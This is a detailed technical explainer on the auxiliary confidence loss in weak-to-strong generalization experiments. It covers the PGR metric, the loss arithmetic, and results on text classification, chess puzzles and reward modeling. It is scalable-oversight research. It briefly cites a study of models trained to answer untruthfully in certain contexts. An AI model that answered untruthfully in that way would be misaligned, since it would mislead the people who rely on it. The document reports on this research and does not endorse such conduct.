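# Where the auxiliary confidence loss helps, does nothing or hurts in weak-to-strong experiments

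## The experiment, the loss and the score

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a large language model to outperform the smaller model that supplied its training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment that measures it. They wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that is hard to study directly. The paper also proposed the auxiliary confidence loss, which changes the training objective to give weight to the large model's own predictions, including those that contradict the labels.

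Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training reinforces the highly rated ones. This depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Their experiment replaces the human rater with a small model and the superhuman system with a much larger one. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how well this supervision works.

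### Three training runs

Each experiment needs one task and three training runs. For a yes/no task, Burns and colleagues split the training data in half, keeping questions that share a premise in the same half. They made the weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. (Finetuning means further training a model on one task after it has learned from a very large body of text.) They then ran the supervisor on the second half and kept its predictions as weak labels. These labels are probabilities, so a label of 0.7 means that the supervisor gave "yes" a 70 percent chance.

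The second run finetunes a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half of the data, using the weak labels instead of the true ones. The third run trains a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. Its test performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done. If the second run uses only ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, it is called naive finetuning. Every improvement or decline from the confidence loss is measured against that baseline.

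In the 2023 experiments, students trained naively on weak labels almost always did better than their supervisors, even though this training pushes a student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, errors included. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would be only as good as the supervisor. Pretraining may explain the improvement. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents, in some form, whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only has to draw that capability out. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth, and finite training isn't enough to overcome that prior.

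Burns and colleagues used models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The design works with any pair of models and any task that has known answers, and it is fast because it needs no human raters. It also gives the researchers true labels to check against, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would lack. They looked at those labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the text-classification datasets out of development, and tuned settings only on smaller models and eight datasets.

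They also name two differences between the experimental setup and the real problem that could make the results too optimistic. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily learn to copy human mistakes from human labels, whereas large models are not pretrained to copy the mistakes of small ones. This matters for the confidence loss because it favors the student's own answers where they differ from the labels, and a student that had learned to predict its supervisor's errors would differ less often where the labels are wrong. Second, the pretraining data already contains human-level answers to many of these tasks, at least indirectly. Capabilities beyond the human level would have no such examples and might be harder to draw out.

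The design has stayed in use with little change. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines its problem with the same three runs and score, and presents the confidence loss in its 2023 form.

### Performance gap recovered

The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

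Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the ceiling model 90 percent and the student 75 percent. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student at 90 percent would score 1, one at 60 percent would score 0, and one at 54 percent would score −0.2.

If the supervisor scores 88 percent, the ceiling 90 and the student 89, PGR is again 0.5, but the gap is only two points. On a test set of 1,000 questions, ten more right answers from the student would raise PGR to 1, and ten fewer would lower it to 0. In the first example, the same ten questions move PGR by only 0.03. A change of d points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by d divided by the gap, so when the gap is small, noise that nobody would notice in the accuracy figures can dominate the score. Noise in the supervisor and ceiling runs is worse because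 it changes the gap itself. If an unlucky training run puts the ceiling at 87.5 instead of 90, the denominator becomes −0.5 and PGR is −2, even though the student beat both of the models it is measured against.

Values like that appear in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a study of models trained to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. It uses the same ratio with a different floor and ceiling, and warns that the values can become arbitrarily large when the two are similar. For one of its methods, the scores on eleven datasets range from −7.01 to 0.96. Their plain mean is about −0.23, which would suggest that the method did harm. The study instead averages the underlying performance figures across datasets before taking the ratio, which gives 0.66 for the same method.

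Other groups handle the problem differently. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports the median PGR across its text-classification datasets, which a single extreme value cannot shift far. The plotting notebook that OpenAI released with the paper also takes a median, after excluding every pair of models in which the supervisor matched or beat the ceiling. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. These precautions are sensible, but the exclusions remove some of the cases with the smallest gap between supervisor and ceiling, and a small capability gap is one of the conditions under which the 2023 paper found the confidence loss unhelpful or harmful.

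PGR also depends on the performance measure used to compute it. Burns and colleagues use accuracy. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no", so a method that mainly corrects a badly placed threshold would raise PGR computed from accuracy but not PGR computed from AUC. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the formula in terms of error above the best achievable instead of performance, which is equivalent when error is the share of wrong answers.

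The same paper adds a second score, the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with a large model finetuned directly on the true labels used to train the weak supervisor. PGR doesn't make this comparison, since its ceiling is a large model trained on as many true labels as the student has weak ones. The outperforming ratio is the error of the directly finetuned model divided by the error of the student. A ratio below 1 means that direct finetuning worked better than using a weak supervisor, which can happen even when the student has a respectable PGR. Few of the comparisons that involve the confidence loss include this check, because they only test whether the loss beats naive finetuning.

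### The loss

Write f for the probability that the student gives to class 1 on some example, and w for the weak label, the supervisor's probability for the same class. Cross-entropy between a prediction f and a target q is

CE(f, q) = −q · log f − (1 − q) · log(1 − f)

and it is smallest when f equals q. Naive finetuning minimizes CE(f, w), so it pulls the student's probability towards the supervisor's.

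The confidence loss brings in a second target, the student's own prediction after rounding. This hardened prediction, v below, is 1 if f lies above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the loss that Burns and colleagues define is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, v)

The first term is ordinary training on the weak label with its weight reduced, and the second rewards the student for being surer of the answer it already leans towards. Their reason for adding it was that a naively trained student picks up the supervisor's mistakes along with its intent. The second term is meant to hold the student closer to what it learned in pretraining. (They found that students trained with it do copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.)

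Cross-entropy is linear in its target, meaning that q enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the two terms collapse into one:

L = CE(f, m), where m = (1 − α) · w + α · v

Training with the confidence loss is therefore ordinary training on altered labels, each a blend of the supervisor's probability and the student's rounded answer. The 2023 paper acknowledges that older methods for learning from noisy labels use the same technique, called bootstrapping.

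The second form shows how the loss affects a single example. A classifier computes f from an unbounded score, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is f − m when m is held fixed, as it is in OpenAI's code. Training therefore moves the student's probability towards m, with a stronger pull the further away it is. Suppose the student's probability is 0.6, its hardened prediction is 1, the weak label is 0.3 and the mixing weight is 0.5. Naive finetuning would lower the probability towards 0.3, but the confidence loss sets the target at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the probability rises slightly.

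The confidence term can reverse the direction of the student's update only because v is rounded. If v were the student's raw probability, still held fixed, f − m would reduce to (1 − α)(f − w). This has the same sign as in naive finetuning but is smaller, so the student would still move towards the weak label.

### Threshold, mixing weight and warm-up

The method has three more settings. The first is the threshold t, which Burns and colleagues reset for every batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it. Their batches held 32 examples, so 16 get a hardened prediction of 1 and 16 get 0. In a batch of four where the student gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the last two count as 0 even though both are above 0.5. This suits their datasets, which they had balanced to have roughly equal numbers of each class. For unbalanced data or more than two classes, they advise working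 out the share of each class from the supervisor's predictions.

Without balancing, the threshold would be fixed at 0.5, and a student that drifted towards answering "yes" to everything would produce hardened predictions that reinforce the drift. In most of their settings balancing had a small or neutral effect, and in a few it helped significantly. They also report bad results from related confidence losses when the data was highly unbalanced or when they left the balancing out. They judge balancing practical only when there are few classes, so anyone using the loss on a task with many possible answers has to do without balancing.

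The second setting is the mixing weight α, whose maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. The third is the warm-up, during which α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20 percent of training. Training therefore starts as almost pure naive finetuning, and the student's own predictions gain influence once it has had some exposure to the task.

Later users do not always reproduce these settings. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and set t to the median of the most recent 32 predictions. OpenAI's released code departs further from the paper, and OpenAI warns in the documentation that the settings are not exactly the same. The code takes the share of each class from the average weak label in the batch, as the paper advises for unbalanced data, and sets the maximum α to 0.5 for every student by default. During the default warm-up, which covers the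 first 10 percent of training, α rises only from 0 to 0.05, then jumps to 0.5 at the next step. A replication that uses these defaults tests a more abrupt version of the method than the one behind the published results.

### When the student overturns a weak label

The size of α decides how much the student's own prediction can do. What follows is arithmetic from the formula, not an experimental result. Suppose that the hardened prediction is 1 and the weak label is below 0.5, so that student and supervisor disagree. The blended target favours the student's class when m exceeds 0.5:

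(1 − α) · w + α > 0.5, which gives w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0.2 the right-hand side is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so the student overturns a nearly undecided weak label of 0.4 but not one of 0.3. At α = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, so the student overturns any weak label above 0. A hardened prediction of 0 gives the mirror image, and at α = 0.2 the student overturns weak labels below 0.625. The boundary shifts during the warm-up because α grows.

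| Mixing weight α | Weak labels overturned by a hardened prediction of 1 | Share of training completed, maximum α 0.5 | Share of training completed, maximum α 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.44 | 4% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | above 0.375 | 8% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | above 0.29 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.4 | above 0.17 | 16% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | any above 0 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 0.75 | all | not reached | 20% |

At low α, the loss lets the student's prediction override a weak label only when that label is close to 0.5. Burns and colleagues found their weak labels typically well calibrated, so about 40 percent of examples labelled 0.4 belong to class 1, and overriding such a label is a modest risk. Only about one in twenty examples labelled 0.05 belongs to class 1, so the student has to be very good at picking out those examples for overriding these labels to help. From α = 0.5 upwards, the loss favours the student's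 prediction whenever it disagrees with the weak label, even when the student is wrong.

The supervisor's labels still have a weaker effect after that point. With α at 0.5, a student at 0.9 and a weak label of 0.1, the target is 0.55. The example lowers the student's confidence considerably, but it cannot by itself move the student across 0.5 to the supervisor's side. Examples can still change sides because the batch threshold moves, or because training on other examples shifts the shared weights. Even so, the supervisor's direct influence on which class an example belongs to is largely confined to the warm-up. In the paper's settings that is the first fifth of training, or the first 13 percent for students with the higher maximum α. The loss then reinforces what the student has learned by the end of that period.

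If this reading is right, results should be sensitive to the length and shape of the warm-up. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reports that the loss needs careful tuning of that phase. The paper argues for rival losses that have no warm-up, so it is not a neutral source, but the arithmetic also suggests this sensitivity. The released code is an extreme case because its α never exceeds 0.05 during the warm-up. A hardened prediction of 1 can therefore overturn only weak labels above about 0.47 in that phase, but on the next step it overturns any label above 0.

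## The 2023 test on 22 text-classification datasets

The confidence loss is best known from a December 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues tested it on 22 public text-classification datasets, with many combinations of supervisor and student size. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and on some datasets it helped little or hurt performance.

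### Datasets, models and training

The datasets are standard benchmarks covering reading comprehension (BoolQ, MultiRC), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA), science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, grammaticality (CoLA) and four kinds of moral judgement from the ETHICS collection. The researchers turned each dataset into yes/no questions. ANLI, for example, labels a pair of texts by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers merged the last two labels, so a model only has to decide whether the first text implies the second.

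For multiple-choice questions, the researchers paired the question with one candidate answer at a time and asked whether that answer was right, keeping as many wrong answers as right ones. A question with one right answer out of four yields two items. The model judges each answer without seeing the other options, and guessing scores 50 percent instead of 25, so these accuracies aren't comparable to published scores on the original benchmarks. Where one class still made up more than 55 percent of a dataset, the researchers randomly dropped items from it until the two classes were equal in size. The test sets are also balanced.

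The models are base models, which have had pretraining but no further training to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with a small two-output classification head. They copied the head's starting weights from those the model uses to write "0" and "1", so the classifier starts from the model's own tendency to write one digit or the other. The supervisors' pretraining compute ranged from about a ten-millionth to about a tenth of GPT-4's. The series doesn't include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a different model of comparable ability.

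Training ran for two epochs (two passes over the data). The mixing weight warmed up over the first fifth of training, or 0.4 of an epoch, so the student's own predictions reached full weight before it had seen half of the weak labels. The researchers stopped training early based on the student's accuracy against the weak labels on a validation set, since using true labels would have been cheating. The confidence loss teaches the student to contradict some weak labels, but this stopping rule favours the checkpoints that contradict them least. The rule may therefore have held the loss back somewhat, though the paper includes no test of this.

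The median covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. The paper gives no separate figure for the other 14, which would have been the cleaner test. Excluding GPT-4 from tuning is the stronger safeguard, since nobody could have fitted the settings to the largest student on any dataset. The higher maximum mixing weight for the largest student is hard to reconcile with this procedure, and the paper doesn't explain how tuning on smaller models led to it.

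### The gain by model size

Naive finetuning already did fairly well on these tasks. Even with very weak supervisors, much larger students recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap. The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with both supervisor and student size, and was often above 50 percent for the largest students. The confidence loss therefore had the most room to improve results where the supervisor was smallest.

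The loss also made the most difference there. If a supervisor scores 60 percent on a task and the ceiling is 90, raising PGR from 25 to 80 percent lifts the student's accuracy from 67.5 percent to 84. Burns and colleagues report that on many datasets the student recovered nearly all of the ceiling performance, even under the smallest supervisors. In OpenAI's announcement, they described the overall result as close to GPT-3.5-level performance from GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor.

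The size of the gain depends on the pair of models. The 25 percent baseline is for the smallest supervisor. According to the paper's introduction, naive finetuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap, and the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80 percent. The two baselines are consistent if the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor. In that case, the loss reaches about the same PGR with either supervisor, but it adds about 55 points with the smallest one and only 30 with the GPT-2-level one. Comparisons with the 2023 improvement in later papers are therefore clear only if they specify the baseline.

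### Small gaps and inverse scaling

Burns and colleagues name two conditions in which the loss does little or does harm. One is a small capability gap between supervisor and student. They offer no mechanism, but simple arithmetic makes the finding unsurprising. When student and supervisor disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If both are 70 percent accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so a student that keeps its own answer gains nothing on average. It also loses information, because the loss gives less weight to the supervisor's probability, which is usually well calibrated. If instead the student is 80 percent accurate, the supervisor is 60 percent accurate and they disagree on 30 of 100 questions, the student is right on 25 of those 30, so it gains by keeping its own answer.

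Whether the confidence loss helps depends on the student's accuracy early in training, when its own predictions start to override the weak labels. A large pretrained model may be much more accurate than a tiny supervisor by then, but a student only slightly larger than its supervisor probably isn't.

The other condition is inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones at a task. On some datasets this happened even when the models were trained on true labels. The 2024 conference version of the paper describes the condition more precisely, as ground-truth performance that "eventually degrades with scale". The confidence loss relies on the larger model already having a better idea of the right answer than its supervisor does. Where the larger model's own idea is worse, the loss reinforces its mistakes. The decline would matter most for the largest students, which otherwise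 benefit most from the loss. PGR is also unreliable on such datasets, because the gap it divides by shrinks as ceiling performance falls.

It is harder to say how much of the size effect comes from the capability gap itself. Small students can only have small supervisors, so the largest gaps all involve the largest students, which also trained with a higher mixing weight. If the student's prediction is 0.9 and the weak label is 0.1, raising the mixing weight from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the training target from 0.55 to about 0.78, which lets the student keep most of its confidence. The higher weight may therefore have contributed to the gain for the largest students, and the lower weight may have limited the gain for the others. Running the largest students at 0.5 and the smaller ones at 0.75 would have separated the effects of student size and mixing weight, but the paper reports no such runs.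 The grid does include large students with fairly large supervisors, which helps separate student size from gap, but not from mixing weight.

### The spread across datasets

Burns and colleagues plot accuracy for each of the 22 datasets, with one curve per supervisor and a dotted line for naive finetuning. They don't tabulate these values or count the improvements and declines. They report that the loss improved performance dramatically on most datasets, but that in some settings it didn't help much or made things worse.

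The accuracy scales differ widely between tasks. One panel runs from 84 to 98 percent, another from 80 to 90, and several from 50, which is chance, to 90. One runs only from 50 to 70, so even the largest model trained on true labels doesn't get far past 70 percent on that task. A 55-point rise in PGR adds 5.5 points of accuracy where the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, and 22 points where they are 40 apart.

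The median shows little of the variation between datasets. About half of the 22 datasets fall below the median of nearly 80 percent, and some of those could have negative PGR. The paper also takes the two medians separately, so the rise from 25 to nearly 80 percent isn't the median change per dataset. For example, if naive finetuning recovered 10, 25 and 90 percent of the gap on three datasets and the confidence loss recovered 80, 85 and 20 percent, the median would rise from 25 to 80 even though the third dataset lost 70 points. Nothing in the paper suggests losses that large, and its statement that most datasets gained dramatically is evidence against them. But the median could be the same with or without a few large losses.

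The paper lists all 22 datasets by name, but for confidentiality its plots identify them only by randomly ordered numbers. Readers outside OpenAI therefore can't tell which datasets gained from the loss, whether it did better on sentiment than on grammar, or which tasks showed inverse scaling. They also can't check whether the largest gains fell on the tasks most likely to have appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data, which would matter for how far the result carries over to superhuman capabilities. Later groups have used many of the same public datasets, but they can compare their results with the 2023 ones only in aggregate.

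### Class balancing

Burns and colleagues say the balanced threshold builds prior knowledge of the class proportions into training. That prior was correct because they had balanced the datasets themselves. The threshold helped significantly in only a few settings.

The prior matters when the supervisor favors one class. If it answers "yes" to 60 percent of the questions in a balanced dataset, at least 10 percent of its labels must be incorrect "yes" answers. A naively trained student can easily learn this bias. With the balanced threshold, the student's own predictions are always evenly split, so the confidence term pushes against the bias. This may explain the few settings where balancing helped a great deal, though the paper doesn't describe them.

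Balancing also introduces errors, because a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 items of each class. The count is off by about 2.2 on average, so even a student that ranked every item perfectly would receive the wrong hardened prediction for about 7 percent of them. These errors fall on the items nearest the threshold, and larger batches would make them rarer. The small harm they do could cancel a small benefit, which would fit the neutral effect in most settings.

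All 22 datasets are balanced, so the experiment doesn't show how the loss behaves when one class is rare. That would often be the case for a safety classifier, because most of the requests it receives are harmless. The paper suggests estimating the class proportions from the supervisor's predictions, but if the supervisor predicts one class too often, that bias would carry over into the threshold.

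### Alternatives that did worse

The appendix covers ten other approaches, most of which did not consistently beat naive finetuning. Those most similar to the confidence loss help explain its design.

Two of them reward the student for moving its probability p away from 0.5. One uses the squared distance, (p − 0.5)², and the other uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. The entropy term printed in the paper is smallest at 0.5, so its sign must be wrong. Both terms helped in early experiments with linear probes, which are classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations while its weights stay fixed. They generally did worse than the confidence loss in full finetuning.

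The simpler terms differ from the auxiliary confidence loss in how they treat an uncertain student. At a probability of 0.55, the entropy term pulls on the student's score with a strength of about 0.05, whereas a hardened prediction of 1 pulls with a strength of 0.45, before any weighting. The simpler terms therefore mostly reinforce predictions the student is already confident in. They also do nothing to prevent collapse, because a student that answers "yes" to everything with complete certainty minimizes them. This probably explains their negative results on highly unbalanced data and without rebalancing.

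Another variant multiplies the student's probability for each class by the supervisor's, rescales the products to sum to 1, and trains the student towards the result. In preliminary tests, this product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two text datasets but did poorly compared with the confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead gave no boost. The table compares the training targets, calculated from the formulas, for one example where student and supervisor disagree and one where they agree. In both examples, the confidence loss uses a mixing weight of 0.5 and a hardened prediction of 1.

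| Method | Target when the student is at 0.6 and the weak label is 0.3 | Target when the student is at 0.8 and the weak label is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Confidence loss | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The geometric mean always lies between the student's probability and the weak label, so it moves the student in the same direction as naive finetuning, but less far. The product makes the student more confident when the supervisor agrees with it, but any weak label below 0.5 lowers the student's probability, however confident it was. Only the confidence loss can move a student further away from a label that contradicts it. Its advantage over the product fits the idea that these students were often right to overrule their supervisors. The comparison rests on preliminary experiments, though, and Burns and colleagues say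 they didn't tune each method optimally. They also note that the product has the advantage of not depending on the other examples in the batch, so it might adapt to text generation.

The researchers also tried removing bad labels instead of overruling them. They trained the student only on the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60 percent accuracy, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent, presumably because losing the discarded examples then hurt more than removing their errors helped. Stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank finetuning, averaging the weights over training, consistency across rephrased inputs and a loss designed for noisy labels did not improve results. On text classification, training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before,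 gave only small gains.

The confidence loss stood out among many methods in a search that repeatedly checked results against true labels, and the winner of such a search tends to look better than it is. This selection effect is unlikely to have produced a 55-point gain in the median over 22 datasets, but it could more easily have produced the small differences reported for smaller students.

### Prompting and what the student already knows

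A developer can also use weak labels without finetuning, by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the datasets, with five examples per prompt. With true labels, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but was competitive with finetuning for the largest. Weak labels gave worse results than true ones, but prompting the largest students with weak labels still matched or beat naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting with weak labels.

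These results suggest why the gain depends on student size. If the largest models can do many of these tasks about as well as a finetuned model after seeing only five examples, they already have most of the relevant knowledge, so their own predictions are worth trusting early in training. Smaller models do badly when prompted, so the confidence loss would reinforce guesses. The models probably saw similar questions in pretraining, which may account for some of this, and the researchers suspect that this exposure inflates prompting results more than finetuning results.

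Another experiment, on a subset of the datasets, suggests why the warm-up might help. A linear probe fitted to the base model with true labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, and full finetuning on true labels averaged 82. A probe fitted with true labels after naive finetuning on weak labels reached 78 percent, noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers. Weak supervision had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model still made some of its supervisor's mistakes. Ordinary training during the warm-up could therefore give the confidence loss better predictions to build on. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used naive finetuning and did not test the confidence loss.

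### Private models and the missing repeat

The models behind the 2023 results are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the experiment, try other mixing weights or look at a single dataset more closely. The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds. A difference as large as the one for the smallest supervisor and largest student would probably appear with other seeds too, but the "slightly worse" results for the smaller students could be partly noise. The 2024 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the same headline figures.

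Tests with public models have covered much smaller gaps in pretraining compute than the 2023 experiment, where the widest was seven orders of magnitude. EleutherAI paired a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so even if the student had been trained on a hundred times as much text, it would have used only about 1,600 times as much compute, a little over three orders of magnitude. EleutherAI's results, which included possible signs of a consistent benefit from the confidence loss, are therefore weak evidence about gaps as wide as seven orders of magnitude.

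Training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision remains an open problem, and in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on it. As of October 2026, the 2023 curves seem to be the only published measurements of the confidence loss on text with a gap of seven orders of magnitude between the weak and strong models.

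## Chess puzzles, reward models and text generation

Burns and colleagues also tested weak supervision on chess puzzles and on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. There is much less evidence about the confidence loss on these tasks than on text classification. The 2023 paper and its 2024 conference version both plot the loss's results only for text classification. Their opening comparison shows the best method for each task: the confidence loss for text classification, training through intermediate model sizes for chess, and extra finetuning on the response text for reward modeling. Neither paper reports whether the researchers tried the confidence loss on chess, but if they did, it wasn't the best method there.

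The one explicit statement about reward modeling is in OpenAI's announcement, where Burns and colleagues write that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". They give no number, so this could mean that the loss lowered accuracy or only that it failed to raise it.

The three tasks also differ in their training setup, which affects how well the loss fits each of them.

| Task | What the student produces | Weak label | Passes over the data | Batch size | Early stopping |
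|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | A probability of "yes" | The supervisor's probability | 2 | 32 | On weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | A written move | The supervisor's most likely move | 5 | 32 | None |
| Reward modeling | A score for each response | A probability computed from the supervisor's two scores | 1 | 220 | None |

### Chess puzzles

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. Each gives a position and the best sequence of moves from it. The model reads the list of moves played so far and writes the next one, which counts as correct only if it matches the first move of the solution. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 50,000 puzzles with true solutions, had them label another 50,000 to train the students, and tested on 5,000 more.

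GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the models already had some knowledge of chess. The puzzles require the best move, which players in those games often didn't make. The puzzle task is therefore similar to the pretraining data but not identical to it.

On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) with naive finetuning was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40 percent when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on text classification it rose. The largest students, which gained most from the confidence loss on text classification, therefore had the most left to recover on chess.

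Larger models solve more chess puzzles before finetuning, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer than they had before. Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show this drop, because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 percent of the puzzles, the ceiling model 70, and the student 35 before training and 25 after. PGR is then 0.1, a small positive score, even though training lowered the student's accuracy by ten percentage points.

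The confidence loss was designed to keep a student from losing knowledge by copying a weaker model, so chess looks like a reasonable place to try it. The baseline may exaggerate the problem, though. The chess students made five passes over the weak labels with no early stopping, and on the other two tasks, students with much weaker supervisors started to lose accuracy within a single pass. Stopping sooner might have preserved some of the chess students' knowledge.

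### Intermediate models and easy puzzles

Bootstrapping with models of intermediate size did help on chess. This differs from the bootstrapping in the noisy-label literature that resembles the confidence loss. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh puzzles for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student, with a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. Compared with direct training, PGR improved, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening.

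Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap with several narrow ones, which suits chess, where naive finetuning works best across narrow gaps. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on text classification and none on reward modeling. The researchers attribute this to PGR on those tasks not falling as the gap widens, which leaves little to gain from smaller steps. On text, the confidence loss helps across wide gaps but has no effect or hurts slightly across narrow ones, so adding it to each bootstrapping step would use it where it has helped least.

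As on text, discarding the supervisor's less confident labels helped on chess only when the labels were very poor.

In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models with true labels but only on easy puzzles, with Elo ratings up to a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. The finetuned models beat their pretrained versions on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well or slightly worse, so even true labels on easy puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones. If weak supervisors fail mainly on hard puzzles, a student that stuck to its own answers on them might keep its pretrained skill, but this experiment doesn't suggest that it would gain any.

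### Fitting the loss to a chess move

The confidence loss can't be applied to chess unchanged. On text, the threshold sorts each batch into two equal halves, "yes" and "no". A chess position has dozens of legal moves, and the right one differs from puzzle to puzzle, so there are no two classes to balance. The obvious replacement for the hardened prediction is the student's most likely move. Losing the balancing might not matter much, since it mainly stops a student from drifting towards one answer for everything, and no single move is legal in every position.

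The weak labels are a bigger obstacle. In text classification, the supervisor's probability shows how sure it is, and at a low mixing weight the student overturns only the uncertain labels. In chess the label is a single move, which has a probability of 1 while all other moves have 0. Burns and colleagues describe no chess version of the loss, so the following is derived from its formula. If student and supervisor choose different moves, the blended target gives a share α to the student's move and 1 − α to the supervisor's. The supervisor's move always has the larger share when α is below 0.5, the student's always does when α is above 0.5, and the two are tied at 0.5.

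The loss would therefore switch abruptly from overturning no labels to overturning all of them. With the 2023 settings, only the largest students have a maximum α above 0.5, so smaller students would never overturn a label. The warm-up takes 20 percent of training, which is the first of five passes over the data, so the largest students would switch two-thirds of the way through that pass. Weak labels that kept the supervisor's probabilities for several candidate moves would restore the gradual transition.

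Chess puzzles also differ from yes/no questions because the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. In that case, a student that keeps its own wrong move does no worse than if it had copied the supervisor's wrong move, but it doesn't learn anything from the disagreement.

### Reward models and the pairwise label

Reward modeling is the task closest to the practical use that motivated the research, because developers use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. Each training example has a conversation, two possible responses and a label, which is 1 if a human rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues used a private mixture of the datasets that ChatGPT's reward models were trained on.

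The model reads each response separately and gives it a score, s₁ or s₂. The probability that the second response is better depends only on the difference:

f = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁))

The probability is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores and 0.73 when the second response scores one point higher. The weak label is computed the same way from the supervisor's scores, so it is also a probability, as in text classification.

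This format suits the confidence loss well. There are only two classes, and swapping the two responses turns f into 1 − f, so the model can't develop a preference for whichever response comes second. If the pairs are in random order, the classes are also balanced, so the balanced threshold would help little. It would also do little harm in batches of 220. By the same calculation as for the text batches, it would give a perfect student the wrong hardened prediction for about 3 percent of pairs, compared with 7 percent in batches of 32. The format is therefore unlikely to explain why the loss didn't work on ChatGPT data.

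Naive finetuning also did badly. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was close to their own size. The accuracies in the plot, including the ceiling, lie between about 60 and 72 percent. If the supervisor and ceiling are ten percentage points apart, a PGR of 10 percent is a gain of one percentage point.

These students also seem to have copied their supervisors more closely than text classification students. The plots of how often students repeat a supervisor's mistakes start at 70 percent agreement for reward modeling and 40 percent for text classification. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy on the true labels often rose early in training, then fell well before the end of the single pass. Stopping each run at its best point raised PGR by about 5 points, but this isn't a usable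 method because it requires the true labels.

Even with that much copying, the confidence loss helps only if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is 62 percent accurate and the two disagree on 30 of 100 pairs. A student already at a ceiling of 72 percent would be right on 20 of those 30. A student at 64 percent, which is more plausible at the end of the warm-up, would be right on 16, barely better than chance and far below the 25 in the earlier text example. On preference data, the student's own answers may not be accurate enough for reinforcing them to help.

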